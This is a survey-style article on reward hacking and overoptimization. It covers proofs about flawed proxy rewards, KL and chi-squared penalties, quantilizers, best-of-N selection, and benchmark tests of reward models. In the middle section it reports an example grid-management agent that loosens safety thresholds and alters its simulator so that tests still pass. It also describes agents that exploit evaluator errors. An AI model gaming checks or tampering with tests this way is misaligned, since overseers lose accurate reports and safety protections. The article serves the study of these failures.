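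In a finite world the test can succeed, but only if it is extremely strict. If people consider no state perfect, a proxy can be catastrophic even if it differs from human values on just one state. The paper's example is a railway junction with two switches and four possible settings, one of which makes two trains crash. A proxy that agrees with people about the other three settings can still give the crash the top score. With 30 switches there are about a billion settings, and a proxy could agree with people on all but one and still be catastrophic. The test can be less strict if people consider several states perfect, because a catastrophic proxy must then misjudge all of them as well as the worst state.

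A proxy that includes every attribute can still fail if it weights them wrongly. Cross and colleagues prove that if the possible combinations of attributes are bounded, then for any efficient state, where no attribute can rise without another falling, some proxy that values every attribute will lead to it. In Neth's example, optimizing a proxy that gives happiness 19 times the weight of beauty reduces beauty to zero, just as optimizing one that ignores beauty does. When happiness has only twice the weight, the robot ends at a true value of 6.47, close to the best possible 6.64.

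### Whether optimization would find the flaw

These theorems establish that bad proxies exist, but not that training would produce one or that a practical search would find its worst output. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this. They call their spiked proxy "not particularly natural" and expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned. Estimating the probability of catastrophe would require knowing how likely training is to produce each proxy.

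Their definition of an optimizer also assumes that search succeeds, since an optimizer must eventually concentrate on the highest-scoring states. But a search that moves in small steps might never find a spike narrow enough to escape random testing. It would get a signal from the spike only if it started on the spike's slopes, which must also be rare enough for random testing to miss. From anywhere else, it would climb towards states that people value too.

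An agent can encounter other flaws without an unusual search, just by pursuing its goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a proxy reward that is correct everywhere except at one state, which is useful only as a step towards the goal. The proxy gives the agent a twentieth of the goal's reward for being in that state. This is enough to make the agent stay there and collect the small reward repeatedly, because it would receive the goal's reward only once and then have to spend a very long time in an ordinary state.

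Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, try to show that failure is typical and not merely possible. They consider an agent that knows its environment and perfectly maximises a fixed proxy based on outcomes. Under their assumptions, the agent's average performance is catastrophic unless the proxy contains a great deal of information about what the designer wants. The minimum is roughly the number of bits needed to identify one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of safe outcomes the designer must list before one is likely to be attainable.

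They suggest that the first number could be terabytes and the second millions or billions, which would make a safe proxy impractical. The conclusion depends heavily on those guesses. Suppose the safety threshold is 0.5, on a scale where the best outcome is worth 1, and optimizing an arbitrary objective achieves about 0.001. If each outcome is attainable with probability one in a billion, their formula gives a lower bound of about four billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which would not by itself make a safe proxy impractical.

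The theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of any other, but a learned evaluator is useful because it generalises. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to groups of outcomes with equal value, and argue that the multiplier would stay large. They assume that the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable. If a large group usually contains at least one attainable outcome, the multiplier could be close to one.

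Experiments are therefore needed to tell whether real optimizers find real flaws. Skalse and colleagues cite a study by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, who built flawed proxies by hand for nine settings and trained agents on them. Reward hacking occurred in five of the nine. This is good evidence that ordinary training can find mistakes without anyone pointing them out, but the other four settings show that a flawed proxy does not always lead to failure.

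### Retraining on the mistakes

When a search exploits an evaluator's mistake, someone can find the mistake by checking the results against a better standard. Developers can then add the overrated outputs to the evaluator's training data with correct labels and retrain the evaluator. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that similar updating works in their model, where a person looks at the current state at regular intervals and rewrites the score to count the attributes that now offer the most value for the resources they use. In Neth's example, the person always rewards whichever of happiness and beauty is scarcer, which moves the world towards the best state even though each score ignores one of them.

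The proof requires the robot to change the world only slightly between updates, and to lower an omitted attribute only when doing so helps the score. Without the second condition, a robot could destroy a great deal for a negligible gain before anyone reacted, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately. The person must also judge the current state correctly and remain able to change the score. If the outputs that fool the evaluator also fool the people who check it, retraining will not correct the mistake.

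Marklund and colleagues agree that designers can usually fix a failure once they have identified it, but argue that there are too many possible failures to list in advance. In one of their examples, an agent that manages an energy grid is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. It loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. Forbidding both actions would remove those two failures, but the agent would still have the same incentive to find others.

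Retraining can also create mistakes. A learned evaluator uses the same parameters to score many different outputs, so correcting its score for one can change its scores for others that nobody has checked. Each round of retraining therefore changes the set of errors, and a search that finds none does not prove that none remain. Such a search is stronger evidence than an error-free random sample that similar searches would also find nothing, but a more capable optimizer may search differently and find errors that the earlier search missed.

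*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, the policy maximising the repaired reward earns at least as much true reward as a chosen reference policy. The repaired reward can still contain mistakes, as long as maximising it does not yield less true reward than the reference policy earns. Marklund and colleagues' theorem is consistent with this result because it covers only proxies that stay fixed. They leave open when continual updating would prevent catastrophe.

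## Proofs about limits on optimization

If an evaluator's worst mistakes occur on outputs that the base model almost never produces, developers can try to avoid them by keeping the trained model close to the base model, usually with a KL penalty. How well this works depends on the measure of closeness, because two distributions can be very close by one measure and very far apart by another.

### What a small KL divergence allows

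Kwa and colleagues prove that when scores are heavy-tailed under the base model, some policy has an average score as high as one likes and a KL divergence as close to zero as one likes. Their Theorem 1 constructs such a distribution of scores. Choose a high level t, multiply the probability of every value above t by the same factor, and make all other values slightly rarer to compensate. If the chance of exceeding t rises from p to a, the KL divergence is

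a log(a/p) + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(1 − p)).

If an error has a Pareto tail, with P(X > x) = 1/x³ for x above 1, then values above 1,000 have a probability of one in a billion and average 1,500. Raising their probability to 1% adds about 15 to the mean. The first term of the formula is then 0.01 × log(10⁷), or 0.16, and the second is about −0.01, for a total of 0.15 nats. Values above a million have a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ and average 1.5 million, so raising their probability to 0.001% also adds about 15 to the mean, but the total is only 0.0003 nats.

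| Values made more common | New probability | Gain in the Pareto mean | KL divergence | Largest possible gain for a standard Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 1,000 | 1% | 15 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| above 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 15 | 0.0003 | 0.02 |

In the second row, training makes the extreme outputs ten trillion times more likely. But KL divergence includes only the logarithm of that factor, about 30, multiplied by how often the trained model produces such outputs, once in 100,000.

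The same construction works for any heavy tail with a finite mean. To add about c to the mean, set a = c/t. For large t, the KL divergence is at most about (c/t) · log(1/p). With the Pareto tail, log(1/p) is 3 log t, so the divergence shrinks towards zero as t grows. With an exponential tail of mean 1, log(1/p) is t, so the divergence stays near c however large t is.

Theorem 2 covers light tails, where a small KL divergence permits only a small change in the mean. For any λ > 0 and any new distribution P,

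λ · E_P[X] ≤ KL + log E₀[e^(λX)],

where E₀ is the average over the base distribution. The inequality holds because the right side minus the left is itself a KL divergence, from P to the base distribution reweighted by e^(λX), and a KL divergence is never negative. For a standard Gaussian, log E₀[e^(λX)] is λ²/2, and the best choice of λ gives a gain of at most √(2 · KL). This formula supplies the last column of the table. For a heavy-tailed variable, E₀[e^(λX)] is infinite for every λ, so the inequality sets no limit.

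The last column also partly answers the question about staying close, because a tight KL limit protects average quality. If quality is Gaussian with standard deviation 1, a policy at 0.0003 nats cannot change expected quality by more than 0.02 in either direction, whatever it does to the score. But the limit does not make a higher score evidence of higher quality. Theorems 1 and 2 together show that the score can go to infinity while light-tailed quality stays where it was. Neither theorem assumes that error is independent of quality.

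Theorem 3 extends the construction to language models, which write their outputs one token at a time. One reweights complete outputs by score, as above, then gives each next token its conditional probability under the reweighted distribution. The reweighting raises the probability of every output scoring above t by the same factor, so the KL divergence between the original and reweighted distributions is the same for outputs as for scores.

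### When a KL penalty is enough

Theorem 4, the favourable result, states that if quality and error are both light-tailed and quality has no upper limit, the expected quality of the model that maximises E[U] − β · KL grows without limit as β falls to zero. The published proof assumes this conclusion in its last step. The theorem also requires quality and error to be independent, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion, and e^(U/β) to have a finite average for every positive β, but its statement omits both conditions.

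With those conditions, the result follows from a factorization. The optimal model multiplies the base probability of each output by e^(U/β), up to a constant. Write f for the density of quality and g for the density of error. Since U = V + X, the joint density after training is proportional to

f(v) · e^(v/β) × g(x) · e^(x/β).

The first part contains only quality and the second only error, so quality and error remain independent. Quality has the same distribution as if the developer had trained on quality itself with the same β. As β falls, that distribution concentrates on better and better outputs.

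The error still makes training less efficient, because shifting it uses up KL divergence. If quality and error are both Gaussian with variance 1, training raises the mean of each by 1/β and uses 1/β² nats. With an exact evaluator, training would reach the same quality using half as many nats. At equal KL divergence, training with the noisy evaluator therefore achieves 71% of the improvement, the same share as in best-of-N.

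Exponential error shows why the second condition matters. It is light-tailed, but if its mean is 1, the average of e^(U/β) is finite only when β is above 1. If quality is standard Gaussian, expected quality approaches 1 as β falls to 1, and below that no optimum exists. With this error, selection by threshold also cannot raise expected quality above 1.

If error depends on quality, the density no longer splits into separate parts for quality and error. For jointly Gaussian quality and error, expected quality at the optimum is Cov(V, U)/β. If an evaluator overrates bad outputs so strongly that this covariance is −0.5, training therefore lowers expected quality at every penalty strength. For other distributions, Cov(V, U)/β is the first-order effect of training on expected quality when β is very large, provided the optimum exists. A strong enough penalty thus ensures some improvement whenever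 better outputs tend to score higher under the base model, but the improvement may not continue as the developer relaxes the penalty.

### Whether training would reach the bad policies

Kwa and colleagues concede that their bad policies are only one family among many that score highly. Which policy a training run produces depends on how training proceeds. They think score and KL divergence would more likely both keep growing, in which case quality might grow too. Sampling alone would hardly ever reveal the policies in the table, because a developer would have to draw about a billion outputs to see one that scores above 1,000, and 10¹⁸ to see one above a million.

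A simple procedure can exploit heavy tails at low KL divergence without any knowledge of the evaluator's flaws. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses a selector that takes the best of N options with a probability proportional to 1/log N and otherwise picks at random. If that probability is exactly 1/log N, the selector's KL divergence stays below 1 nat for every N, because the KL divergence of best-of-N is less than log N nats. Suppose the score is all error, with P(X > x) = e^(−√x). The selector's average error is then about 10 at N = 1,000, 17 at a million and 31 at a trillion. The average error has no upper limit, but it grows so slowly that a developer would need an astronomically large N to make it very large.

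Some ways of using the KL penalty push training towards the bad policies. Many developers adjust β during training to hold the KL divergence near a fixed target. Kwa and colleagues imagine a model whose KL divergence is capped in this way, and which can adjust the quality of its ordinary responses, how often it exploits the evaluator, and how extreme those exploits are. Once exploits supply most of the score, making them more extreme raises it most. To make room for this under the cap, the model can either exploit less often or let ordinary quality fall back towards the base level, and the second lowers the score much less. They think quality would probably end near its starting point.

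### Chi-squared divergence

KL divergence fails here because it takes the logarithm of how much more likely each output has become. The chi-squared divergence uses the factor itself:

χ²(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y)² / π₀(y) − 1.

The sum 1 + χ² is the average of π(y)/π₀(y) over the trained model's outputs. In the Pareto example, the shift with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats has a χ² of about 100,000, and the one with a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats has a χ² of about 100 million. Moving further into the tail increases χ².

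A limit on χ² also limits the error. Write w(y) for π(y)/π₀(y). The trained model's average absolute error is the base average of w · |X|, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

E_π[|X|] = E₀[w · |X|] ≤ √(E₀[w²]) · √(E₀[X²]) = √(1 + χ²) · √(E₀[X²]).

The mean error after selection is therefore at most √(1 + χ²) times the root-mean-square error before selection. This bound holds for any relationship between error and quality, and for any tail with a finite average squared error.

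For best-of-N, the winner's position u in the ranking has density N · u^(N−1), and integrating its square gives 1 + χ² = N²/(2N − 1). At N = 100 this is 50.25, whose square root is 7.1, so the bound limits the winner's mean error to 7.1 times the root-mean-square error in the base distribution. For the Pareto error, the root-mean-square value is 1.73, so the limit is 12.3. If the evaluator's scores consisted only of this error, the winner's error would average 6.3, about half the limit.

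A version of the bound for changes in the mean shows when selection must improve quality. The average error can rise by at most √χ² times its standard deviation, so any gain in score beyond that has to come from quality. With Gaussian scores, best-of-N is certain to raise average quality if the error's standard deviation is less than 91% of the score's at N = 4, 75% at N = 10, 36% at N = 100 and 15% at N = 1,000. When quality and independent Gaussian error each have variance 1, the error's standard deviation is 71% of the score's, so the guarantee covers N = 10 but not N = 100. Best-of-100 still works well for that evaluator, with an expected quality of 1.8. The guarantee is much weaker because it has to cover the worst possible dependence between error and quality.

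Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, propose penalising χ² during training. If the model maximises E[U] − (β/2) · χ², the optimal weight on an output is

π(y)/π₀(y) = max(0, (U(y) − λ)/β),

where λ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. The weight grows in proportion to the score, whereas under a KL penalty it grows exponentially. With β = 0.1, raising a score from 1 to 2 adds 10 to an output's weight under the χ² penalty but multiplies it by 22,000 under the KL penalty.

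One of their examples shows the difference with four possible answers. A base model gives a decent answer, worth 0.5, half the time and a useless one, worth 0, 49% of the time. It gives each of two rare answers 0.5% of the time; one is excellent, worth 1, and the other is worthless. A developer fits a reward model to 100 comparisons between pairs of the base model's answers. There is a 13% chance that neither rare answer appears in the data, and the reward model may then score the worthless one 1 and the excellent one 0.

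With β = 0.1, the KL-penalised model gives the worthless rare answer 60% of the time. Its average quality is 0.20, below the base model's 0.255. The χ²-penalised model gives that answer 3% of the time and the decent one the rest of the time, for an average of 0.48. Since the two penalties are on different scales, it is fairer to compare them each at its best β. Average quality is then 0.42 with the KL penalty and 0.49 with the χ² penalty, out of a possible 0.5 from always giving the decent answer. The KL penalty's shortfall is moderate here, but Huang and colleagues give a more elaborate construction in which it performs poorly at every β.

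Their training method changes one line of direct preference optimization, which fits a language model to people's preferences without a separate reward model. The change adds π/π₀ to the logarithm of π/π₀ used in the original. They prove that, for a suitable β, the resulting policy is nearly as good as any policy whose outputs the base model produces often enough for the data to cover. The proof assumes that people's choices follow a standard model of preferences, and the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the range of true rewards.

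### Rényi penalties and a reassurance about best-of-N

KL and chi-squared divergence belong to one family. The Rényi divergence of order α is

D_α(π ‖ π₀) = log( E₀[w^α] ) / (α − 1).

The Rényi divergence of order α approaches KL divergence as α falls to 1 and equals log(1 + χ²) at α = 2. As α goes to infinity, it approaches the logarithm of the largest factor by which any output has become more likely. Higher orders penalise large factors more.

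Hölder's inequality, which generalises Cauchy–Schwarz, bounds the average error for any α above 1 if |X|^(α/(α−1)) has a finite average. Heavier tails therefore require a larger α, which means a stricter measure of distance. For a tail of 1/x³, any α above 1.5 gives a bound, including χ² (α = 2). A tail of 1/x² has infinite variance, so a limit on χ² does not bound the error, and α must be above 2.

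Zhang and colleagues, whose training experiments also favour Rényi penalties over KL, prove a related bound. They assume that for some positive θ and K,

P(|U| ≥ x) ≤ 2 · exp(−(x/K)^θ).

When θ is below 1, this allows tails heavier than exponential. If the Rényi divergence is limited to D nats, the average score can rise by at most a constant times (D + a constant)^(1/θ). The average score therefore cannot go to infinity at a fixed limit, and they conclude that the penalty prevents catastrophic Goodhart "in the reward model". That qualification matters because the theorem bounds the score, not quality, so a model could reach the maximum permitted score entirely through error.

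They extend the argument to best-of-N. Its Rényi divergence is at most log N, so its expected score grows no faster than about (log N)^(1/θ), and they infer that best-of-N does not show severe catastrophic Goodhart behaviour. But the bound on the score implies little about quality, as an example within their assumptions shows. Let quality be standard Gaussian and let the error X be independent of it, with P(X > x) = e^(−√x), so that θ = 1/2. At N = 1,000 the winner scores about 58 on average and its expected quality is about 0.08. At N = 1,000,000 it scores about 209 and its expected quality is about 0.04. The score grows like (log N)², as the theorem allows, while expected quality falls back toward the base average, as the theorem on threshold selection with heavy-tailed error would predict.

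The assumption also excludes the heaviest tails, such as Pareto and lognormal tails, which eventually exceed any decaying exponential of a power of x. With the 1/x³ error, the largest of N draws grows like the cube root of N, from 6.3 at N = 100 to about 135 at a million, and the logarithmic bound no longer applies. No output can become more than N times as likely, which still limits the harm but does not make high scores informative.

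### Bounded scores

Another remedy is to bound the scores and leave the penalty unchanged. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded score rules out catastrophic Goodhart in their sense, which requires the score to go to infinity.

The limit has to apply to each output's score. If no single score can exceed 1, outputs that the model produces 1% of the time can contribute at most 0.01 to the average. If the developer instead leaves individual scores unlimited and applies a function with a ceiling only to their average, a tiny proportion of outputs with enormous scores can push the result close to the ceiling with almost no KL divergence from the base model. Kwa and colleagues show that every near-optimal policy then has roughly the same quality as the base model.

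In best-of-N, clipping scores at a ceiling creates ties. If the developer breaks ties at random, choosing from a large batch amounts to picking a random output from all those that scored above the ceiling. In the earlier example, the evaluator has Student-t error (3 degrees of freedom) and answers are equally likely to be right or wrong. Without clipping, the chosen answer is right 52% of the time at N = 100,000. Clipping every score above 2 to 2 raises this to 74%, and increasing N further doesn't change it. This is slightly higher than the best accuracy without clipping, which occurs at N = 11.

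With Gaussian error, the same clipping makes results worse. The clipped evaluator levels off at 87%, whereas the unclipped one approaches 100%, because clipping discards whatever information the highest scores carry.

Some tasks depend on that information. Profits from trading shares are heavy-tailed, and Kwa and colleagues point out that a trading system rewarded on clipped profits would get no extra reward for gains beyond the clipping limit and no extra penalty for losses beyond it. In other tasks, clipping can be harmless. For example, researchers who train agents on Atari video games routinely clip each change in the game score to between −1 and 1.

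Bounds also do nothing about error that depends on quality, since a worthless output can still have the highest score.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave the name "quantilizer" to an agent that chooses at random among the best-scoring outputs instead of maximising. The abstract in MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a maximiser whose goal is to win money on the stock market, whether or not it causes a crash. The forum post *when to use quantilization* repeats the definition of a q-quantilizer, which returns a random action from the top proportion q of the base distribution, ranked by the explicit score. With q = 1%, a developer could draw 10,000 outputs and return one of the 100 highest-scoring at random. Drawing a million outputs and choosing at random among the top 10,000 would put no more optimization pressure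 on the evaluator.

The guarantee takes one line to prove. A quantilizer makes no output more than 1/q times as likely as before, so for any cost c that is never negative,

E_quantilizer[c] ≤ E₀[c] / q.

If the base model causes some harm once in a million outputs, a 1% quantilizer causes it at most once in 10,000. This bound depends on the average cost under the base model, but not on how heavy the cost's tail is otherwise or how cost relates to quality.

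Best-of-100 also makes any output at most 100 times more likely, so it has the same guarantee. The quantilizer achieves a slightly higher expected score within that limit. With Gaussian scores, its output averages 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.51 for best-of-100. The quantilizer is the best possible policy for someone who knows only that the evaluator overrates outputs by at most k on average under the base distribution. In the worst case, all the overrating falls on the outputs whose probability has risen most, so a policy that multiplies some probability by m can guarantee no more than its expected score minus k · m. For a given m, the policy with the highest expected score spreads all the probability evenly over the top 1/m of outputs, which makes it a quantilizer.

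This also gives a way to choose q. If scores are standard Gaussian and k is 0.01, the guarantee is 1.66 for the top 10%, about 1.94 for the top 3% and 1.67 for the top 1%. If k is 0.1, the best choice is to keep nearly the top fifth of outputs, and the guarantee drops to 0.90.

The guarantee depends on the base distribution being safe on average. The forum post justifies this assumption for an agent that learns from a teacher's demonstrations, because a teacher might forget to penalise some possible failures but probably not those the teacher often commits. Long tasks also pose a problem. If an agent quantilizes each of 20 steps separately, choosing from the top half each time, some sequences of steps can become 2²⁰, or about a million, times more likely than under the base distribution. Limiting the increase to a factor of 100 for the whole sequence would allow a factor of only about 1.26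 per step.

### The price of caution

All these methods limit the influence of very high scores, so they lose quality whenever those scores are right. Suppose 1% of a model's outputs score 1, and the rest score 0.5 and are worth 0.5. In one case the top 1% are worth 1, and in the other they are worth 0. Best-of-1000 returns a top-scoring output almost every time, so its quality is nearly 1 in the first case and nearly 0 in the second. The χ²-penalised policy with β = 0.1 returns a top-scoring output about 6% of the time, so its quality is 0.53 in the first case and 0.47 in the second. The scores are identical in both cases, so no rule that uses only scores can do well in both.

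Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, work out how much caution helps when rewards are bounded and a developer knows only the evaluator's root-mean-square error ε under the base model. They compare each method with a good reference policy, whose coverage C is its value of 1 + χ². Their bound on how far best-of-N falls short of that policy has two terms. The first, roughly C/N, shrinks as N grows because larger batches are more likely to contain a good answer. The second, √N · ε, has the same source as the Cauchy–Schwarz bound and grows because larger batches reach more of the evaluator's mistakes. Even with the best N, the shortfall can be of order ε^(2/3). Ignoring constants, an error of 0.001 could produce a shortfall of 0.01.

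Both the growth with N and the ε^(2/3) limit can provably occur. The proof constructs a bad case tailored to each N, so it does not imply that quality declines with N on every task. If no output's probability under the reference policy exceeds a fixed multiple of its probability under the base model, best-of-N with a well-chosen N does nearly as well as any method can.

Their alternative, inference-time pessimism, applies the χ² penalty without retraining the model. It works in three steps:

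1. Draw N outputs, score them, and solve for the λ that makes the average of max(0, (U − λ)/β) equal to 1.
2. Go through the outputs and accept each with a probability proportional to that weight.
3. Return the first one accepted.

With enough samples, the result depends on β and hardly on N. For the right β, the shortfall is of order √C · ε, and no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case. Finding the right β requires knowing both C and ε. Developers usually don't know them, so they have to choose β by trial and error.

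Huang and colleagues compared the two methods at N = 8,192, using the language model Phi-3-Mini on school mathematics problems. With the smallest and weakest of four reward models, best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the base model, while pessimism raised it by 0.9%. With the largest and strongest, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and pessimism by 12.4%, a difference well within the margin of error. The comparison favours pessimism, though, because the researchers used the best β for each case but kept N fixed.

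A quantilizer can give up much more quality when excellent outputs are rare and the evaluator scores them highly. If quality and error are independent Gaussians with equal variance, a 1% quantilizer reaches an expected quality of 1.9, while best-of-N reaches 3.4 with a million samples and keeps improving as more are drawn.

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, adjust the level of caution for each prompt by estimating the shape of its score distribution and moving between exponential and linear weighting. They report better results than fixed strategies in a range of tests. Because their scores lie between 0 and 1, they use "heavy tail" in an unusual sense, to mean that many outputs score close to the maximum. In their model, a prompt with a tail parameter of 2 has 10% of its outputs within 0.01 of the maximum, while one with a parameter of 0.5 has only 0.01% there. They argue that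 caution gives useful protection when high scores are plentiful but wastes good candidates when they are rare.

That rule can work if the shape of the score distribution happens to correlate with the evaluator's reliability on those prompts. It cannot distinguish the two cases with the top 1%, because the distribution has the same shape in both.

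## Tests with reward models and checkable answers

Whether cautious selection methods are worthwhile depends on how real evaluators err. Testing this requires measuring both the tail of the error and the quality of the highest-scoring outputs. Quality is easy to measure when answers can be checked, as with mathematics problems that have a known result or programs that must pass a set of tests. The tail of the error is harder to measure, and researchers have mostly measured the tails of scores instead.

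### The tails of two reward models

In 2024, Kwa and colleagues examined two openly available reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model from the OpenAssistant project and the 7-billion-parameter Starling 7B-alpha. They had both models score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). They also had Starling score 16,000 short texts written by the chat model Llama 2 7B.

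They compared the scores with Gaussian and exponential distributions and applied the Hill estimator, a standard tool for measuring heavy tails. The estimator takes the K largest values, divides each by the (K+1)th largest, and averages the logarithms of these ratios. If P(X > x) falls off as 1/x^a, the average stays near 1/a over a range of K.

The small model's scores for random tokens and Starling's scores for the Llama texts both looked approximately Gaussian. The Hill estimates for the Llama texts never stabilized. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. They had a heavier tail than a Gaussian and included one extreme outlier, and the Hill estimate was about 0.20 among the largest scores, which would correspond to a power law with an exponent of 5. Kwa and colleagues gave more weight to the Llama texts, because a chat model is a more realistic base model than a generator of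 random tokens.

Sampling reveals little about the far tail, so they also searched for high-scoring sequences with a method that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise the score. They then considered a policy that writes the best sequence they found 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like Llama. Llama itself would write that sequence with a probability of about e^(−1340), so the policy's KL divergence is about

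0.01 × (log 0.01 + 1340) ≈ 13.35 nats.

The paper reports a gain in average score of 0.0257, but its printed rewards work out to a gain of 0.0190, which is 1% of the difference between 2.2377 for the sequence and 0.3329 for Llama's usual outputs. A minus sign is probably missing, because a usual reward of −0.3329 would give 0.0257.

Either gain is tiny for such a large KL divergence. A score threshold with a divergence of 13.35 nats keeps about one output in 630,000, and with Gaussian scores it would raise the average score by nearly five standard deviations. Under a KL penalty, training would make the sequence common only if β were below about 0.002.

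The search is fairly good evidence that Starling had no enormous flaw that was easy to find. It is weaker evidence about fluent text, because the sequence was probably gibberish. Its log-probability of −1340 over 133 tokens is about −10 per token, close to what a random choice among Llama's 32,000 tokens would give. Kwa and colleagues also point out that they could search only a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. The sample of 16,000 Llama texts could also have missed a rare flaw. If one Llama output in 100,000 received a wildly inflated score, a sample of that size would contain none of them 85% of the time.

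### From light-tailed scores to light-tailed errors

These measurements concern the score U, while the theorems concern the error X. If quality and error are independent, one follows from the other. An output can score above t by having quality above some ordinary level v and an error above t − v, so

P(U > t) ≥ P(V > v) · P(X > t − v).

If the error is heavy-tailed, the right-hand side eventually exceeds any decaying exponential, and so does the left. A light-tailed score would therefore mean that the error is light-tailed too.

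If error and quality are not independent, very low quality can offset a large error in the score. Suppose a few outputs would do great harm, the amount of harm has a Pareto distribution, and harm does not affect the evaluator's scores. An output that does 1,000 units of harm and scores 2 has a quality of −1,000 and an error of 1,002. The scores can be Gaussian while the error is as heavy-tailed as the harm, and choosing the highest score does not reduce the harm.

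Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that a light-tailed score can conceal heavy-tailed quality and error, but they do not expect this in practice. That seems reasonable if quality means how much readers like an answer, but it is a less safe assumption if quality includes rare disasters.

### Quality by score rank

Because best-of-N uses only the ranking of the scores, Gui and colleagues can express its expected quality with an identity that does not involve the size of the scores. Rank the base model's answers to a prompt by score, on a scale u from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and let Q(u) be the average quality of answers at rank u. If there are no ties, the expected quality of the best-of-N winner is

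∫₀¹ Q(u) · N u^(N−1) du.

The factor N u^(N−1) is the density of the winner's rank, so rescaling the scores without changing their order leaves the result unchanged at every N. The percentage of winners that come from the top eighth of the ranking is 66% at N = 8 and 99% at N = 32.

The identity also shows that the value of one more draw depends mainly on how Q changes near u = N/(N + 1), because a new answer changes the outcome only if it beats the current winner. This point is the 75th percentile of scores for the fourth draw and the 99th for the hundredth. Gui and colleagues prove that the curve of expected quality against N cannot change direction more often than Q does. If quality always rises with score rank, drawing more samples never lowers expected quality.

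Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, state a stronger theorem, that expected quality changes direction at most once as N grows. Their version covers any bounded, non-negative measure of quality, which is too broad. Suppose an evaluator's answers are

- right in the top 0.1% of scores,
- wrong in the rest of the top tenth,
- right between the median and the 90th percentile,
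- wrong below the median.

The winner's rank lies between a and b with probability b^N − a^N, which gives these results:

| N | Chance that the chosen answer is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 3 | 61% |
| 10 | 36% |
| 45 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

Accuracy rises, falls and rises again. If Q itself changes direction at most once, the theorem holds and a developer can safely stop at the first decline. Here, a developer who did that would stop at N = 3 and miss the much better results at N = 5,000.

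Any test that stops at some N can similarly miss a change at larger N. A defect confined to the top 1 in 10,000 scores can shift the result at N = 32 by at most 0.3% of the range of quality, which is too little for most experiments to detect. At N = 10,000, the same defect affects 63% of choices.

### Six failures among 65 pairings

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, released a public benchmark that includes answers whose correctness a program can check. Gui and colleagues used it to measure how often best-of-N fails in practice. They tested 13 learned reward models on five tasks: mathematics, graduate-level science questions, a broad knowledge test, Python programming and following precise instructions. Each task had about 500 prompts, with 32 answers per prompt. Four language models, including Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, wrote the answers.

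For each of the 65 task–model pairs, they compared the accuracy of the four highest-scoring answers with that of all 32. The difference, which they call tail excess, was negative in six pairs, all in Python programming. The table shows these six. Ranking accuracy is the share of right–wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher, and the last column is the loss in accuracy from the best N to N = 32.

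| Reward model | Ranking accuracy | Tail excess (percentage points) | Best N | Loss by N = 32 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus 7B | 54% | −1.4 | 2 | 5.9 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 51% | −2.8 | 2 | 4.3 |
| Starling 7B | 39% | −15.7 | 1 | 16.5 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 46% | −3.9 | 1 | 4.5 |
| InternLM2 7B | 45% | −11.4 | 1 | 17.1 |
| Nemotron 340B | 48% | −6.8 | 1 | 7.6 |

Only Eurus clearly showed selection helping at first and then doing harm, the pattern that makes overoptimization hard to notice. Skywork's decline could be due to chance. The other four evaluators ranked wrong programs above right ones more often than not, so selection did harm from the second sample onwards. A developer could discover this by comparing pairs of answers, without studying extreme scores. One of the four, Nemotron, has 340 billion parameters, so large size did not prevent the problem.

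Gui and colleagues list the Starling model they used as Starling-RM-7B-alpha, the same reward model whose scores for Llama's texts looked Gaussian to Kwa and colleagues. On programming tasks, choosing the answer Starling scored highest out of 32 was 16.5 points less accurate than choosing at random. The two studies used different kinds of text, and nobody has reported the tail of Starling's scores on these programs. But Starling's ranking accuracy was 39%, so the failure follows from how its errors depend on quality and doesn't require a heavy tail.

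The high-scoring wrong programs looked polished. They were about 13% longer than other wrong programs and more likely to parse, define the required function and include a description of it, but less likely to contain examples or checks. Gui and colleagues caution that these are correlations and do not show what the reward models responded to.

Failure also depended on which model wrote the programs. Eurus's top four answers were 13.0 points more accurate than average for programs by Llama 3 8B, but 12.7 points less accurate for programs by Claude 3 Haiku. The other five failing reward models also did well on some models' programs and badly on others'. An evaluator's results on one model's outputs may therefore be a poor guide to how well it will select among another's.

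The results for the other 59 pairs do not establish that their evaluators are safe at large N. With 32 answers per prompt, the experiment cannot distinguish an evaluator whose top 1% is excellent from one whose top 1% is worthless, as long as the top few percent look good on average.

#### A failure caused by the input format

In a second experiment, Gui and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each of 500 competition mathematics problems and 1,319 school mathematics problems. Four reward models scored every answer, once with the question and once without it. With the question included, none of the four showed a statistically clear decline up to N = 256.

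Without the question, one reward model, the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3, was most accurate at N = 3 on the competition problems and lost about six points by N = 256. The 1% of answers it scored highest went from 5.4 points better than average to 3.1 points worse.

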